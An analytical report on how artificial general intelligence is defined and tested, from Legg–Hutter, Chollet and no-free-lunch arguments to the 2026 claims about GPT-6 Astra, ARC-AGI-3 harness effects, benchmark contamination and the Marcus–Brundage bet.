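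1. It considers every program that could be producing its environment and discards those that don't fit what it has seen so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
3. It works out which plan would earn the most reward on average across those programs, and takes the first step of that plan.

If a lever has paid out five times in a row, AIXI will usually pull it again, because "this lever always pays" is a shorter program than "this lever pays five times and then stops".

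No computer can run this procedure. To find out whether a program fits its observations, AIXI has to run it, and some programs run forever without producing the next observation. Identifying all of these would require solving the halting problem. The same problem prevents a computer from calculating $K$ exactly, because a shorter program that hasn't finished yet might still produce the environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable". A computer can keep improving its estimate of an agent's score, but it can never determine how close the estimate is. A practical test has to use a rougher estimate, for example by trying the agent on a random sample of short programs and stopping each one after a fixed time.

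Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and gives each at most $t$ steps per decision, so a decision takes time proportional to

$$t \times 2^l.$$

Limiting AIXI makes it computable, but it would still take far too long to run. If each program gets one second and $l$ is 100 bits, which is about twelve characters of text, a single decision would take about $10^{30}$ seconds, or $4 \times 10^{22}$ years. Every additional bit doubles the time, and a program that could hold a conversation would need far more than 100 bits.

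So the ideal agent, AIXI, can't be built. But universal intelligence is a scale, and every real agent, including a person, falls somewhere below AIXI on it. An engineer who raises a program's score makes it more intelligent by this definition, even if no program can reach the top score.

Computable agents can get as close to AIXI's score as we like. The rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, so the rewards left after enough steps barely affect the total. A finite table that copied AIXI's choices up to that point would score almost as well as AIXI, and any finite table is computable. But nobody knows how to fill in the table, which would also be impossibly large. The result shows that such agents exist mathematically, but it gives engineers little reason to think they could build one.

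Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as "not feasible", arguing that no finite system could perform strongly across all computable environments. That would be a good objection to a definition that required strong performance everywhere, but Legg and Hutter's formula takes a weighted average and sets no pass mark. The lack of a pass mark is a limitation, because we can use the formula to rank two systems but not to decide whether either is AGI.

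### Learning efficiency

An agent can get a high universal intelligence score because it learns quickly or because its designers built in a lot of useful knowledge. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that only the first should count. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and he corrects for three things. *Priors* are what the system has before it starts to learn, *experience* is the practice and data it gets, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the test departs from what it practised. If we leave out the weights for each task's importance and the details of how training is organised, his formula looks roughly like this:

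$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of} \; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet's definition would distinguish between two robots that can both load the dishwasher in nine out of ten unfamiliar kitchens if one had practised in 20 kitchens and the other in 20,000. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first would be more intelligent, though a customer would find them equally useful. A third robot that works perfectly in one kitchen because an engineer programmed every movement would have skill but almost no intelligence. The full formula measures these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

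To measure how efficiently a language model learns, one has to decide where to start counting its experience. A model may learn a new game from three examples in a prompt, which looks very efficient, but it was first trained on a large part of the internet. That training could count as experience, or as a prior because it happened before the game. The choice makes little difference in Chollet's formula, which adds priors and experience together. What humans inherit from evolution counts too, which is why Chollet wants to compare general AI with humans and give the machines similar priors.

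He therefore uses a much narrower range of tasks than Legg and Hutter do. His definition always refers to a stated scope, which for general AI is roughly human. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes that a more intelligent system is automatically a more general one, because it can acquire a broader range of skills. That doesn't quite follow, because a system that learns very efficiently may do so only within a small scope. For example, it might learn any board game from ten rounds of play and never learn to cook.

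The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. An elderly judge may be slow to learn anything new and still reason better about a hard case than a quick student. Chollet would call the judge's reasoning a skill, the product of earlier intelligence. His definition is reasonable for researchers who want machines that adapt, but an employer would usually care more about the skill.

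The same machine can count as AGI under one approach but not the other. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported in May 2026 that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He praised their coding, mathematics and increasingly general reasoning, but said they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

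### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of AGI often cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no system could learn everything. Wolpert and Macready published a well-known version in 1997.

A forager finds red, brown and white mushrooms and wants to know which kinds are edible. Each kind is either edible or not, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible rules:

| Rule | Red | Brown | White |
|---|---|---|---|
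| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If she learns that the red and brown ones are both inedible, only rules 1 and 2 remain. If she then guesses that the white ones are inedible too, she is right under rule 1 and wrong under rule 2, and the opposite guess does just as well. The same happens whatever the first two labels are, because two rules always remain and they disagree about the third. Averaged over all eight rules, every method of guessing is right half the time, whether it looks for patterns or bets against them.

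This result depends on an average that treats all eight rules as equally likely. Suppose that mushrooms in this forest are usually all alike, so that rules 1 and 8 each have a probability of 40% and the other six share the remaining 20%. One forager expects the third mushroom to match the first two when they agree, and guesses "inedible" when they differ. She is right under rules 1, 3, 5 and 8, which is about 87% of the time. Another forager also guesses "inedible" when the first two differ, but expects the third to differ from them when they agree. He is right about 13% of the time. The first forager does better because her *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others, suits the forest.

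Treating every rule as equally likely means assuming that the true rule almost certainly has no pattern. If mushrooms differed in 20 yes-or-no features, there would be about a million kinds and $2^{1,048,576}$ possible rules for answering yes or no about each kind. Nearly all of these rules are patternless. Fewer than one in a thousand could be described in even eleven fewer bits than the full list of answers takes. If a world's rules were picked at random, nothing could learn there, including people.

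The theorem rules out a learner that beats guesswork on average when every conceivable problem counts equally. It still allows a learner that succeeds on the structured problems of our world, where unsupported objects fall and people mostly use words as they did yesterday. It also doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, because their weights favour simple environments rather than treating all problems equally.

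Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to dismiss definitions that require success at "literally anything computable". They also argue that a fixed amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each one. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but somebody who learns arithmetic once can use it for cooking, carpentry and tax returns. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, but note that it can hurt when they have to share limited space in the model. How much performance a real system loses by handling more tasks therefore has to be measured, and can't be derived from the theorem.

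### Are people general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. We are bad at chess, for example, because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He said we seem general to ourselves because we can only judge ourselves on problems we can imagine (Fast Company, 2025).

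LeCun has also supported this view with a counting argument. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain can receive $2^{1,000,000}$ different signals from one eye. A rule that answers yes or no to each signal is one of

$$2^{2^{1,000,000}}$$

possible rules. Even if a brain could store $10^{16}$ bits, it could be in at most $2^{10^{16}}$ states and so could apply at most that many rules. The exponent $2^{1,000,000}$ has more than 300,000 digits, while $10^{16}$ has 17. The brain can therefore represent almost none of the possible rules.

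The calculation is right, but it counts every rule equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Almost all of the missing rules have no pattern. The calculation also applies to any computer with finite memory. A laptop can represent almost none of these rules, but we still call it general-purpose because it can run the programs people want to write.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. But he argued that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Such a system, he said, could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747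 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

His argument about Turing machines is the weaker of the two. Almost any programmable device counts as an approximate Turing machine, including a 1970s home computer, so the property does little to distinguish general intelligence from anything else. Running a program is also easier than learning it. The claim that one system could learn anything computable is false if read strictly. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can write another that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. This sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however long the sequence runs.

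A better argument is that people invented calculus and aircraft, although evolution never selected for the ability to do either. This shows that human learning extends well beyond the problems it evolved to solve.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer Hassabis directly in a 2026 paper. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and say it wouldn't matter if they were, because a brain with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him. This is true, but it concerns how well people perform rather than how broad their abilities are. A person who played ten thousand different games at a mediocre level would lose to a specialist program at every one, but would still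 have much broader ability than any of those programs.

LeCun and Hassabis seem to disagree less than their language suggests. People aren't universal, and Hassabis never said they were. They can learn an enormous variety of useful things, as Goldfeder and colleagues also accept. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether "general" is a good word for this ability, and ordinary usage favours Hassabis. Fortune (2026) reported a month later that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, so he could defend the concept without claiming that anyone had achieved it.

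Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system qualifies if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, because a checklist of skills would never be complete. They expect specialised systems to do best, and argue, for example, that different systems should handle protein folding and laundry folding.

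The proposal demands more than most definitions of AGI, because exceeding people at *any* human task is harder than matching them at most tasks. A critic who thinks AGI is too ambitious should object even more to this proposal. Speed alone also doesn't account for priors or experience. A system that already knew a task would appear to learn it instantly, a mistake Chollet's formula tries to avoid. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined and say that readers can choose their own definition.

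They argue for specialisation partly by claiming that generality is "intractable", citing results that show planning problems are very hard in the worst case. They concede that these results don't make planning impossible in practice.

### Is AGI relative to a choice of tasks?

Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) tries to turn these concerns into theorems. It defines AGI as a relationship between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution that says how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for computing, memory, data, time and tools. An agent has to satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, transferring what it has learned, and knowing how confident to be. The condition for breadth is

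$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn from the distribution $\mu$, and $\Pi$ is the score of agent $A$ within budget $B$. If the pass mark $\theta$ is 70% and the tolerated failure rate $\delta$ is 5%, the agent must score at least 70% on at least 95% of the tasks, weighted by how common they are.

The first theorem is that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. This is certainly possible, but the proof uses two distributions with only one task each, one that the agent does well and one that it does badly. People who call a system general have more than one task in mind.

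*The Relativity of AGI* claims to prove that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop an agent from being AGI. The proof works by adding tasks that the agent fails, but it needs the change to be larger than the tolerated failure rate. If an agent fails 1% of tasks and the definition tolerates 5%, about 4% of the distribution would have to shift onto tasks that the agent fails before it stopped qualifying. Only an agent already at the limit could lose its status through a tiny change, as with any threshold.

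The theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap. The definition of robustness tolerates some failures, but the theorem implies that an agent isn't robust if some disturbance, such as rewording the questions, harms its performance on any tasks. If rewording harms performance on 1% of tasks and the definition allows 5%, the agent is still robust. The final step of the proof works only when the tolerance is zero.

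*The Relativity of AGI* also presents a theorem about transfer as a limit on how far learning can generalise. The theorem states that the expected gap between an agent's average score on $n$ practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same distribution is at most

$$\sqrt{2I/n}$$

where $I$ measures how much the trained agent's state depends on the particular tasks it practised. With $I = 50$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small $I$ therefore makes practice scores *more* reliable as a guide to new tasks, although the paper draws the opposite conclusion. Nothing in the formula stops an agent from doing well on both.

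The final result is that no algorithm can always decide correctly from an agent's code whether the agent is AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what programs do. But Rice's theorem applies to programs with no limit on how long they run, and the agents in this definition have a fixed budget. With a finite list of tasks, a checker could run the agent on each one until its budget ran out and add up the results. This might take far too long, but it is computable.

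*The Relativity of AGI* also argues that schemes for an AI to improve itself repeatedly make no sense if they depend on the AI certifying its own generality. Even if the theorem held, a system could improve without a certificate by testing its successor on a large sample of tasks and keeping the better version, much as companies already do with their products.

The useful part of the paper is its starting point, which adds two things a claim about AGI should specify: how often each task comes up and what resources the system may use. This doesn't show that ordinary claims are "undefined", which is what the paper concludes. "Tall" is also relative, because a tall child may be shorter than a short adult, but people usually know which comparison a speaker intends and can ask if they don't. Most people who talk about AGI have in mind something like the work humans do now, which is vague but still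 meaningful.

The same reply applies to the paper's claim that predicting when AGI will arrive is a category error. "AGI by 2030" is too vague to check, but a more specific prediction can be checked. For example, someone could predict that by 2030 a system that costs less than a typical salary will do 90% of the office jobs advertised in 2026 as well as the median worker in each job.

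## Testing whether a system meets a definition

A definition of AGI gives a target. To show that a particular system has reached it, a tester should do five things:

1. State the definition and the pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Choose tests that cover everything in the definition.
3. Fix the *harness*, which is the software around the model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. Decide which people provide the human baseline, and what help they get.
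4. Check whether the model saw the questions during training, and whether the answer key is right.
5. Report the parts of the definition that nobody tested.

Tests can make a system look better or worse than it is. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. It also warns that a test taker can fail just because the procedure is unfamiliar or the questions are hard to perceive. Similarly, a language model can score well because it memorised the answers, or badly because its harness garbles the picture on the screen.

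Setting the test and pass mark before seeing the results also matters. Otherwise, a tester can choose a test that the system happened to pass, and a critic can raise the pass mark above the system's score.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the announcement, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He also said that what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their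 needs, however engineers implement its memory. This could be the start of a criterion, but he didn't say how much learning would be enough or how to measure it.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that he credited Astra. But AGI already existed by the billion-dollar-app standard he used earlier in the year, so Astra could have brought it about in September only if he had adopted a stricter standard without saying so.

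Huang also had a financial interest. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. That is a good reason to ask him for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

Neither man named a test that would settle the matter. Accounts differ on whether Brockman gave a definition. The Next Web says he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", while AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. I doubt the disagreement matters much, because the phrase is too vague to test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans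 the phrase refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and what tools they may use.

The consultancy Forrester did publish its criteria in advance, in August 2025. They require a system to teach itself, collaborate and build software tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies them and concludes that Astra has reached "competent AGI", the lowest of four stages. Publishing first protects Forrester from the charge that it fitted the definition to Astra. But a competent AGI only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, and most people would call such a system narrow.

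Forrester also cites no test of one of its criteria, carrying out related tasks over several days. Its main evidence comes from a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games rely only on basic concepts that people share, so knowing a lot of facts helps little.

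R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation launched the test, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on top at 0.50%. About six months later Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
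|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the harness makes a large difference at every setting. Astra scored higher using the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than using the standard harness with maximum effort.

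The reason is memory. On the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. These help a great deal, but Astra still has to reconstruct the reasoning behind its earlier conclusions. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to keep earlier work available. ARC Prize found that on games Astra solved both ways, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

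Either score is suitable for its own purpose, as long as the tester chooses the purpose first. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies, because it gives every model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra can't yet do. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for testing whether the system can learn these games as well as people do, because the people in the study kept their memories between moves, and OpenAI designed these memory features to work with the model.

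Results from different harnesses are easy to mix up, as they are in Forrester's article. It reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness, and cites the software libraries Astra wrote during play as proof of tool-building. But ARC Prize observed the libraries in a third setup, PRO-LONG, where Astra could run code. ARC Prize warns that PRO-LONG results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

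ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is an impressive result, because leaving out the people who gave up probably makes the baseline harder to beat. ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the environments. This means that each game is solvable by at least some people, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

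Counting actions leaves out the other resources a system uses. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to Chollet's definition. Astra needed few moves in each game, but only after an enormous amount of training, which Chollet's formula also counts. Efficiency can also be measured in money. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human participants $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. At those rates, the same money would have paid people to attempt more than a thousand games.

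When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this when Astra got one. This caution is reasonable because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

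According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said at the launch that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose from below 1% to at least 62.7% in about six months. By that standard, the result is still substantial progress in learning unfamiliar games.

### What researchers have and haven't tested

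A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared the model's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the years. It found no generally accepted test. The evidence for Astra falls into several groups, including some tests that a language model can't take by itself:

| Test | What it involves | Evidence about Astra |
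|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| Turing's imitation game | Conversing like a human | Results from earlier GPT models only |
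| Lovelace Test | Creating something that the system's designers can't explain from its design | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's home | None possible without a robot |

ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 itself, while OpenAI reported most of the other scores. AGI Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

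The percentages mean little without a human baseline. A score of 57% is probably higher than any single person could get on Humanity's Last Exam, but it would be far too low as an accuracy rate for bookkeeping. The baseline also has to come from the same test. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the best systems reached 66.3% on OSWorld, within six percentage points of human performance. That human baseline doesn't apply to Astra's 72.6%, which is a score on OSWorld 2.0.

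A tester has to begin with the definition of AGI, because it determines which tests are relevant. One example is the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says that people often attribute the test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, so they are far from meeting a definition that includes physical work. But Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues, leave physical abilities out of their definitions, so a failure to make coffee is irrelevant to whether a system meets them.

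A newer model usually does at least as well as an older one, so an older model's pass is a reason to expect the newer model to pass, but it doesn't replace a new test. For example, a company might train its new model to say that it is an AI. That model could be better than the older one at everything useful and still fail Turing's test, because the judge would ask whether it is an AI.

Evaluators should also credit each achievement to the model responsible for it. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow. AGI Society points out that an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. If the proof survives independent checking, it will be strong evidence of the unreleased model's mathematical ability. Astra's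 role is evidence only that it can formalise a proof, which is useful but much less impressive.

The September 2026 evidence supports different verdicts under the definitions given earlier in this report. Astra almost certainly exceeds Emerging AGI, but it is unclear whether it is Competent AGI because there is no agreed list of tasks or pass mark. Applying the Hendrycks definition would require testing Astra in all ten domains, including memory that lasts between sessions. Applying the definition in OpenAI's charter would require evidence about paid work, which puzzle games can't provide.

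### Contaminated and flawed tests

A benchmark is *contaminated* if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Its questions can also be flawed, so that correct answers are marked wrong. In 2026 OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found both problems in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. The Decoder reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

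These two defects can make each other worse. Suppose the tests for one problem only accept a repair that names a new function `clean_input`, but the instructions never mention the name. A good programmer who calls it `sanitise` fails, while a model that remembers the original repair passes. If 16% of the problems were like this, an excellent programmer who had never seen them might score about 84%, and a model that scored 95% might have done better only because it remembered the repairs.

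Mathematics benchmarks also contain flawed questions. Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, so comparing its score directly with scores on the original would be misleading.

The best protection against contamination is to use questions that didn't exist when the model was in training. OpenAI did something like this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the vulnerabilities were public and it might have learned about them in training, so OpenAI built another version from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026. Private questions, such as the games behind ARC Prize's main scores, also help, but a developer can still train a model on public games of the same kind, so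 a good score could partly reflect practice.

### The Marcus and Brundage test

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on a test. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and say that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Under their bet, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

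| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write accurate, engaging obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most able people | Write a Pulitzer-quality book; write an Oscar-quality screenplay; make a Nobel-quality discovery; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

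The rules of Marcus and Brundage's bet settle several questions that vague claims leave open. Both sides must agree on the panel of judges that decides the outcome. Developers can adapt a system to a task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. The bet excludes physical tasks, partly so that it doesn't depend on progress in robotics.

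The pass mark is very high. A system that did all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the remaining four, so it would have to match some of the most able people alive. Almost no human would pass. Several readers of Marcus and Brundage's post objected to this, and I think they are right if we treat the test as a minimum standard for AGI. A system that passed would be hard to dismiss as narrow, but a system as general as an ordinary person might still fail.

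Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped develop the Hendrycks definition but answered Huang's claim with these ten tasks instead. The dates don't support the strongest version of this accusation, since Marcus and Brundage published the tasks almost two years before Astra and well before the Hendrycks definition. But it is fair to expect anyone with two definitions to explain why the harder one applies.

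Another reader worried about flukes, because a system that usually invents legal cases will occasionally write a brief without any. The mathematics task has the best answer to this. Marcus and Brundage amended it so that a system has to convert all of 20 papers from different areas. If a system succeeds with each paper 90% of the time, independently, its chance of converting all 20 is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%.$$

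If the system has a 99% chance of succeeding on each paper, its chance of succeeding on all of them rises to about 82%. Success on every paper is therefore reasonable evidence of reliability, and the other tasks would be better tests if they also specified a number of attempts.

As of September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, according to a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He is a party to the bet, so this is weaker evidence than a ruling from the judges. Some of Astra's results look close to success. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task, but its games are much simpler than most commercial games. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the mathematics task, but OpenAI chose that proof, and the task requires 20 papers from different areas. I expect an AI to succeed at some of the easier tasks before the deadline, and I wouldn't be surprised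 if a fair trial showed that one had already been achieved.

### The argument that human-level intelligence is already here

Some researchers had declared victory well before Astra. In February 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a comment in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence means competence across many domains, with enough depth in each. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every domain or a mind that works like a human's.
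2. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
3. Large language models show the required breadth and depth.
4. They therefore have general intelligence.

The first premise is plausible, because it is strange to judge *human-level* intelligence by a standard that no individual person could meet.

The most direct reply to Chen and colleagues is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, a longer version of a response they published in *Nature*. Their two main objections are that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI, which originally required flexible competence and the ability to transfer learning to new situations, and that success on benchmarks, which developers can often game, doesn't show that a system has this flexibility. They think people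 are mistaking better and better statistical approximation for intelligence.

The historical objection from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is only partly right. They treat economic definitions of AGI as a later change, but Gubrud's original use of the term was already partly economic. They also appeal to Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, but it sets no threshold for AGI, so it can't be used to show that current systems fall short.

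Their objection to benchmarks is much stronger, because it gives a reason to doubt the third premise. A person who passes the bar exam can usually also handle a client who cries, lies or brings the wrong documents. We can't assume this of a model, because a jagged profile makes success at one task a poor guide to success at a similar one. If models are less consistent than people, the same test result is weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's, which also weakens the second premise.

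Calling the models "statistical" adds little to this. If statistical approximation worked reliably in new situations, users would have no reason to care about the label, and if it didn't, the failures themselves would be the objection. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the dispute because Astra's results on it are evidence of adaptation to something new, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues said was missing, although only in small games with fixed rules.

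The blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* endorses a philosophical essay by Ed Feser, who argues that the *Nature* comment's definition of intelligence is inadequate. Someone who thinks intelligence requires more than the right behaviour can consistently accept every test result and still deny that the system has general intelligence. But they aren't predicting that the system will fail at anything, so their objection doesn't affect definitions based on performance.

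Researchers who helped start the field also disagree with one another. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with language models, because predicting the next word well requires knowing a great deal about the world. People with brain damage can lose language and still play chess or do mathematics, but he says that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separate in these models. Joscha Bach replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says that it only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how efficiently the models learn and Goertzel's is about originality, and the definition that Chen and colleagues used includes neither.

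I think Chen and colleagues are right that the best models can attempt at least as broad a range of tasks as a person can. But benchmark scores from early 2026 were not enough to show whether the models are deep and reliable enough in each domain. A better test would give models and ordinary adults the same long list of unfamiliar tasks, with several attempts at each, and compare how often and how badly they fail.

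## Sorting impossibility claims, and the claim that intelligence cannot be computed

No system has clearly met the stricter definitions of AGI, so arguments that no machine ever could are still worth checking. Some claim that no program can meet these definitions, while others claim only that current training methods won't find one that does. The first claim is much stronger, but critics sometimes conflate the two.

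### Five kinds of impossibility

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments against language models by the limit they allege on the models' ability to generate human-level language. "Human-level" could mean that people can't distinguish the text from a human's in any setting, even when experts check the facts and reasoning. The last column below adds what would refute each kind of claim.

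| Kind | Claim about human-level language | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No algorithm can produce it | Penrose on Gödel's theorem | A program that produces it, however slowly |
| Intractable | Every algorithm for it takes too long | Fodor on the frame problem | A program that is fast enough on the cases that come up |
| Unlearnable | A fast program exists, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | LeCun on world models | A language model that learned it |
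| Not representable | No setting of a language model's parameters would produce it | "Stochastic parrots" | A setting that works, however anyone found it |
| Category error | It isn't a computational process at all | Meaning without grounding | No performance, because the claim isn't about performance |

The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument concerns the *frame problem*, the problem of working out what an event changes and what it doesn't. Someone who moves a lamp knows, without checking all their beliefs, that the shadows will move and the gas bill won't change. A program that checked every combination of changes to just 50 beliefs would have to check about $10^{15}$ of them. The problem is intractable in general, but Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve it exactly. Guerzhoy therefore reads him as arguing only that human-level language *may* be intractable.

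LeCun argues that language models lack a *world model*, an internal model of how things work that lets a system predict what will happen next. Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim about what networks learn, not what they can represent, because large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms. It remains open whether training on text would produce a world model.

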